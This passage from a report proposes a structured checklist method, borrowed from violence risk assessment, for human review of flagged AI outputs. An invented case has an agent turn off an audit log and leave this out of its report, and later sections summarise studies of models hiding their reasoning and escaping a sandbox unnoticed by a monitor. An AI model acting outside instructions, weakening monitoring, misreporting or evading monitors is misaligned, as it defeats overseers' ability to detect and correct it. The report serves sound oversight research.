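All three studies used raters recruited online, who usually had no special knowledge of the subject. A security engineer reviewing code might catch many errors that such raters would miss, which would raise the limit on the gain from routing. Newer AI models make fewer errors, which tends to lower it. Shi and colleagues also left out tasks that AI already did nearly perfectly, so their 12.7% comes from difficult material and may be too high for an ordinary mix of outputs. An organisation can estimate its own figure by having reviewers judge a random sample of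 outputs without seeing the AI's verdict, then establishing the correct answer wherever reviewer and AI disagree. The sample has to include outputs on which the AI was confident, because a confidence threshold would never send those to a person.

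## A structured procedure for human review of AI outputs

No published study seems to have tested structured professional judgment (SPJ) as a way of reviewing AI outputs. In the closest work, Acklin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the items of an SPJ instrument, but to assess a man who might commit an attack rather than the output of an AI system. The procedure below is therefore a proposal. Research on violence supports some parts of it, experiments on AI review support others, and some parts have no support from either.

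### A precedent from dog bites

Researchers have applied SPJ to new subjects before. Acklin and Velasquez adapted it to questions of criminal responsibility, and *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* (Hogue, Howell and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for judging whether a dog will bite someone. In the UK, people who assess dogs for the courts need no training in risk assessment and don't have to consider any particular factors. Some rely on provocation tests, such as taking away the dog's food with an artificial hand. Animal shelters use similar tests, sometimes to decide whether to euthanise a dog, although behaviour in a shelter is a poor guide to behaviour in a home.

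Hogue and colleagues would begin by defining the behaviour. They choose bites to humans and leave out growling, lunging and attacks on other dogs. They also leave out severity, because it depends partly on the dog's size. The next steps are to collect the evidence on risk factors, group it into a list of items, and write a definition and guidance for each item. Assessors would then need training and a registration system. Finally, researchers would test whether assessors agree, whether their ratings predict bites, and whether the new method does better than the current ones.

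An organisation that reviews AI outputs could follow the same order. If it writes the items before defining the problem, "unsafe behaviour" may cover both a mistyped file name and the theft of customer data, which probably have different warning signs.

In one study of dog rehoming organisations, staff screened adopters on 37 factors they thought important, but only four had evidence linking them to human safety. If experienced reviewers of AI outputs drew up a list, it might include just as many items unsupported by evidence. Nobody has built the dog-bite tool yet, so the proposal is a precedent for transferring the method but not evidence that the transfer works.

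### Rating the items

An invented case shows what each part of SPJ could look like in AI review. A company has an AI agent move a customer database to a new server overnight. During the move, the agent spends eleven minutes with the audit log turned off, so there is no record of who read the data in that time. An automated monitor flags this, and a reviewer has to decide how to respond.

The HCR-20 groups its items into past, recent and future problems, and the same grouping suits an AI agent. The items can draw on the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), which describes effective monitoring as detecting whether a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy that nobody has approved. The items below are illustrations that no one has tested.

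| Period | Item | Present? | Relevance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | The agent has done something similar before | N | – | Logs of its last 40 tasks |
| Recent | It made a technical mistake | P | Moderate | One command changed six settings |
| Recent | It acted outside its instructions | Y | High | Task description |
| Recent | It made its work harder to monitor | Y | High | Server settings |
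| Recent | Its report left the action out | Y | Moderate | Final report |
| Recent | It read outside text that could contain hidden instructions | Don't know | – | Browsing record missing |
| Future | It can still reach sensitive data | Y | High | List of permissions |
| Future | Any harm would be hard to reverse | Y | High | Nobody can recall copied data |

The fixed list is the best-supported part of the procedure. Violence risk instruments with a fixed list do better than unaided judgment. In AI review, a list that always included deception would have covered the question GPT-5-mini left out when it split up the conversation about gardening.

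The "don't know" rating keeps missing information separate from a "no", and Laake and colleagues' study gives good reason to separate them. In the example, the browsing record is missing, so nobody can tell whether the agent read anything suspicious. An N for outside text would mean that it had not. The reviewer can ask for the record or treat the gap as a problem to fix.

The case for copying the relevance ratings is weaker, because they did not improve predictions of violence. They may help the reviewer decide what to fix, but an organisation short of time could drop them and lose little accuracy.

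### Explaining the action and imagining the next one

The reviewer now writes a formulation, which here means a short account of why the agent turned off the log. One possibility is that logging slowed the transfer and the agent had been told to finish by 6 a.m. Another is that the agent followed hidden instructions on a web page to copy the data elsewhere, and turned off the log to hide the copying.

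The two accounts predict different evidence. If the agent was stealing data, the company's network records should show a transfer to an unknown address during the eleven minutes, but they show data going only to the new server. The reviewer can also have engineers run copies of the agent in an isolated system. If the agent turns off the log in nine of ten runs with the deadline and none of ten without it, the deadline is probably part of the cause.

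Daniel's hospital has no such test, so formulation may be more useful for AI than for people. But this is an inference with almost no support in the violence research. Reruns can also mislead, because an agent may act differently in a test than in ordinary use.

For scenarios, the reviewer can borrow Hart and Logan's four prompts:

- **Repeat:** The agent turns off the log again during the next move.
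- **Milder:** It turns off a log that contains nothing sensitive.
- **Worse:** It reads hidden instructions on a web page and copies customer data while the log is off.
- **Twist:** A human intruder takes advantage of the gap in the log, and the agent has no part in the theft.

The last scenario matters because the missing log would be dangerous even if the agent had a harmless reason for turning logging off. Scenarios have even less research behind them than formulations, so their value for AI review is a guess. They are probably worth the time only for serious cases.

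### From a rating to a response

The HCR-20 ends with separate ratings for future violence, serious harm and imminence. A reviewer of AI outputs could likewise record how likely it is that the action was harmful, how bad the harm could be, and how soon someone has to respond. Unlike the HCR-20, the review form should keep likelihood separate from the amount of work a case needs. Recording likelihood as a percentage would make it easier to check later and produce fewer ties than a three-level scale.

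In the example, the reviewer estimates from the network records that there is a 2% chance the agent was stealing data. The possible harm is severe, and the matter is urgent because the agent will move another database tonight.

The plan then deals with causes. The company removes the agent's permission to change log settings, sets an alert for any agent that tries, starts keeping the browsing record, and drops the 6 a.m. deadline. These steps are worth taking even at 2%, since they take little effort and also cover the intruder scenario. A reviewer who could only approve or block the action might have approved it and left the permission in place.

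The results from youth probation offices and Swiss wards give some support for deciding in advance how to respond to each rating. They don't show that doing so reduces violence, but a rating can prevent harm only if it changes what people do.

### The flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge case

A real case shows how much can depend on the rule for acting on a rating. It concerns a user's conversations with an AI rather than the AI's outputs, but it followed the same sequence of automated flag, human review and response.

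On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned one of the killer's ChatGPT accounts the previous June. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

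Accounts of the company's internal discussion differ. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim, and O'Leary's letter confirms only the flag, the review, the ban and the decision not to refer the case to the authorities.

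OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary explains that a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat, and writes that the company would refer the same account today. A rule that requires a named target treats a user's silence about one as a "no", where an SPJ assessor would see missing information. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company now also assesses escalated cases "using structured criteria", with help from behavioural experts. That sounds closer to SPJ, but the company hasn't published evidence that the new process is more accurate.

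The ban also had a foreseeable weakness, which is that a banned user may open another account. This user had a second one. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found the second account only after the killer's name became public. A reviewer writing scenarios in June 2025 might have included this possibility and asked for closer checks, though it is easier to see in hindsight.

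The original decision may have been better than it looks in hindsight. To judge the old threshold, we would need to know how many similar accounts reviewers had seen and how many of those users harmed nobody. A looser threshold finds more dangerous people but also sends the police to more harmless ones. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without the number of accounts reviewed and the results of the police inquiries, outsiders cannot calculate how often a referral was justified.

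### What review achieves when harm is rare

Suppose an organisation produces 100,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are harmful. An automated score flags 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which gives 90 + 999 = 1,089 flags. Reviewers look at every flagged output and escalate 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. All these rates are invented, and the reviewers' rates would be a good result in practice.

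| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the reviewer escalates it | 72 | 50 | 122 |
| Flagged, but the reviewer dismisses it | 18 | 949 | 967 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Review makes the alarms much more reliable, since 59% of the escalated outputs are harmful, compared with only 8% of the flagged ones. But the reviewers also let through 18 harmful outputs that the score had flagged, which raises the total missed from 10 to 28.

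Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. Without reviewers, the organisation could block all 1,089 flagged outputs. Compared with that policy, review releases 949 harmless outputs and 18 harmful ones, or about 53 harmless outputs for each harmful one. If releasing a harmful output is more than about 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking all flagged outputs is better, even before counting the reviewers' pay. Review may therefore be the right choice for a customer-service chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but it may not be for an agent with access to a power station's controls.

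Overall accuracy does not show any of this, because 99.92% of verdicts are right with review and 99.90% would be right if the organisation approved every output without looking.

A better review form could help only with flagged outputs. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful outputs are flagged. If the form led reviewers to escalate 90% of those instead of 80%, they would find 81 instead of 72. Even perfect reviewers couldn't find more than 90, because they wouldn't see the other ten.

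Those ten are also very hard to find by checking at random. An audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs would find about 0.1 harmful ones on average, so about nine audits in ten would find none. Finding none would be only weak reassurance, because by a standard statistical rule it means that the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the 98,911 unflagged outputs would include almost 300 harmful ones, and the score would be catching about a quarter of the harmful outputs instead of 90%. The organisation would have to audit about 25,600 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten.

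Reviewers could use the same effort better by auditing the unflagged outputs with the highest scores. If five of the ten missed outputs were among the 2,000 that came closest to a flag, checking 1,000 of those would find two or three. Auditing only these outputs would miss harmful outputs with very low scores, so part of the audit should stay random.

The organisation can also plant outputs that it already knows to be harmful. If reviewers escalate 80 of 100 planted outputs, their true escalation rate for such outputs is probably between 71% and 87%. However, planted outputs may be easier to recognise than real harmful ones, particularly if the same people invent them every month.

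Time limits how thorough the review can be. If each flag took as long as the faster of Acklin and colleagues' two human raters spent on one case, reviewing 1,089 flags would take more than 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Two stages would be more practical. Reviewers could spend five minutes rating the items for each flag, then 45 minutes on a formulation and plan for each of the 122 flags they escalate, for a total of about 180 hours. The short first stage resembles the daily ward checks, which have better evidence of preventing violence than long assessments do, but the settings are too different for this to be more than a hint.

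### Four ways to combine the score and the reviewer

The table uses the 1,089 flags to compare four ways an organisation could fit the form into its review process. The hours assume five minutes for a quick look and ten for a completed form. The cost and accountability columns are inferences, because no study has compared the designs on either.

| Design | Evidence on accuracy | Reviewer hours | What the record shows |
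|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the score and may override it freely | Overrides of reoffending scores usually reduced accuracy or left it unchanged | 91 | Who approved the output, but not whether they checked it |
| Reviewer rates the items before seeing the score | In experiments, people who judged first were less influenced by AI advice, whether it was right or wrong | 348, including 1,000 unflagged outputs | What the reviewer thought before and after seeing the score |
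| Reviewer rates the items and a formula combines them | A formula beat clinicians' overall ratings of suicide risk, using the clinicians' own observations | 348, including 1,000 unflagged outputs | How each rating contributed to the verdict |
| A rule sends uncertain cases to a reviewer with a form | Routing clearly helped in one of three AI studies | 50, if the rule sends 300 cases | Why each routed case got its verdict, but no human view of the rest |

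**Free override** is the easiest design to introduce but the hardest to defend after something goes wrong. If a reviewer approves an output that later causes harm, the organisation can blame the reviewer for not overriding the score. But it can't tell from the record whether the reviewer examined the output, and it may have given the reviewer only five minutes to do so. Requiring reviewers to cite a specific fact that the score doesn't include would improve this design, for the same reasons as in probation.

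**Rating the items first** has a practical problem that the experiments on AI advice mostly avoided. If reviewers receive only flagged outputs, they already know the score was high, so hiding the exact number achieves little. The organisation would have to mix in unflagged outputs, which is why the table includes 1,000 of them. These can also serve as the audit, but they lower the share of harmful outputs in the reviewers' queue from 8% to about 4%, and reviewers who rarely find anything may pay less attention.

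**A formula** needs past cases to fit its weights, and harmful cases are slow to collect because they are rare. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights for the eight items in the example would take 120 to 160 cases. At a harm rate of 8%, 160 flagged outputs would include only about 13 harmful ones, too few to show which items matter. The organisation could start with equal weights and fit them later.

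A formula also can't respond to a decisive fact that isn't on the list. If a reviewer sees that an agent has emailed a password to a stranger, the total score shouldn't matter. A separate box for such facts would let the reviewer escalate at once, and someone could later check how often the cases flagged there turned out to be real problems. The box needs a strict definition and regular checks, because the officers in Hanson and colleagues' study overused a similar space for "unique" risk factors.

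**Routing** takes the least reviewer time if most cases never reach a person, but it depends on the AI being less sure when it is wrong. In the example, reviewers would skip the clearest flags and look only at borderline ones. This wouldn't help them find the ten harmful outputs that the score missed unless the rule also sent them some of the highest-scoring unflagged outputs. The organisation would also be responsible for hundreds of automatic decisions that no employee made, so someone would have to be accountable for the threshold and its results.

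An organisation could test most of these four designs on one set of cases. Reviewers would rate the items, record a verdict, see the score and then record a final verdict. The organisation could then compare the score alone, the item total, and the reviewers' first and final verdicts, and calculate what various routing rules would have achieved. Free override would need a separate group of cases, because filling in a form first changes how reviewers approach the score.

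The comparison needs correct answers that don't depend on the reviewers. Planted outputs supply some of these. For the rest, a separate team could investigate every case where the methods disagree and a sample of those where they all agree. Until such a trial has been run, rating the items first looks like the best choice for flags that could involve serious harm, mainly because it produces the data needed to test the other designs. The evidence that it makes final verdicts more accurate is mixed.

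### Items without validation and cases without answers

SPJ instruments for violence rest on decades of follow-up studies. No comparable studies exist for the actions of AI agents, and any evidence may soon be out of date. The risk factors for human violence change little from one decade to the next, but an organisation may replace its AI agent every few months, and an item that predicted one model's failures may be useless for its successor. Organisations could collect useful evidence faster by pooling their cases, but only if they define harm and rate the items in the same way.

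A reviewer can sometimes find out quickly whether an AI's output is correct by running a piece of code, but in other cases there may never be a clear answer. For example, an AI might propose a research project that sounds sensible but would waste a year, and nobody would find that out unless someone carried out the project.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points.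 Most models did little better than chance.

Replacing expert reviewers with an AI for this task would therefore have been a mistake in August 2026. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred projects succeeded. Experts with the same training may share blind spots, which would raise their agreement without making them right. The gap also varied with the comparison, and Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals answered different research questions.

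In the study, agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68%, counting only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, an error that a second reviewer can easily correct. However, part of the rise comes from leaving out the doubtful judgments, and an organisation still has to decide what to do with an output when its reviewers are unsure.

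Experts also disagree when no AI is involved. Acklin and Velasquez describe a Hawaiian study in which three court-appointed examiners independently judged whether each defendant was criminally responsible. All three agreed in 23 of 50 cases. For serious escalations, an organisation could have two reviewers rate the items separately before discussing them, and keep both sets of ratings. If reviewers often disagree on an item, its definition probably needs work.

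### Agents that may mislead the reviewer

People assessed for risk of violence often have reasons to lie, so SPJ assessors check interviews against files. In AI review, the equivalent of an interview is the agent's own account, including the reasoning many models write before they act. Reviewers and automated monitors have relied on this reasoning to find out what an agent was trying to do.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

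*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, these tests don't show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

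In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do. An automated monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

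Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training can make models better at controlling what they write. They acknowledge that these are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable.

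None of these tests involved human reviewers using a structured form, so the following recommendations are inferences. Reviewers should rate the items from records that the agent can't alter, before reading the agent's explanation. If the agent wrote no reasoning, they should rate its intention as "don't know", because the lack of a stated bad motive is not evidence of a good one. They shouldn't lower a rating because of a convincing explanation unless other evidence confirms that explanation.

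The form also can't make up for evidence that nobody collected. In the database example, the reviewer could rule out a large theft only because the network equipment kept records that the agent had no permission to change. If the agent had controlled those records as well as the audit log, even a careful reviewer with a good list of items would have had little to rate except the agent's own report.
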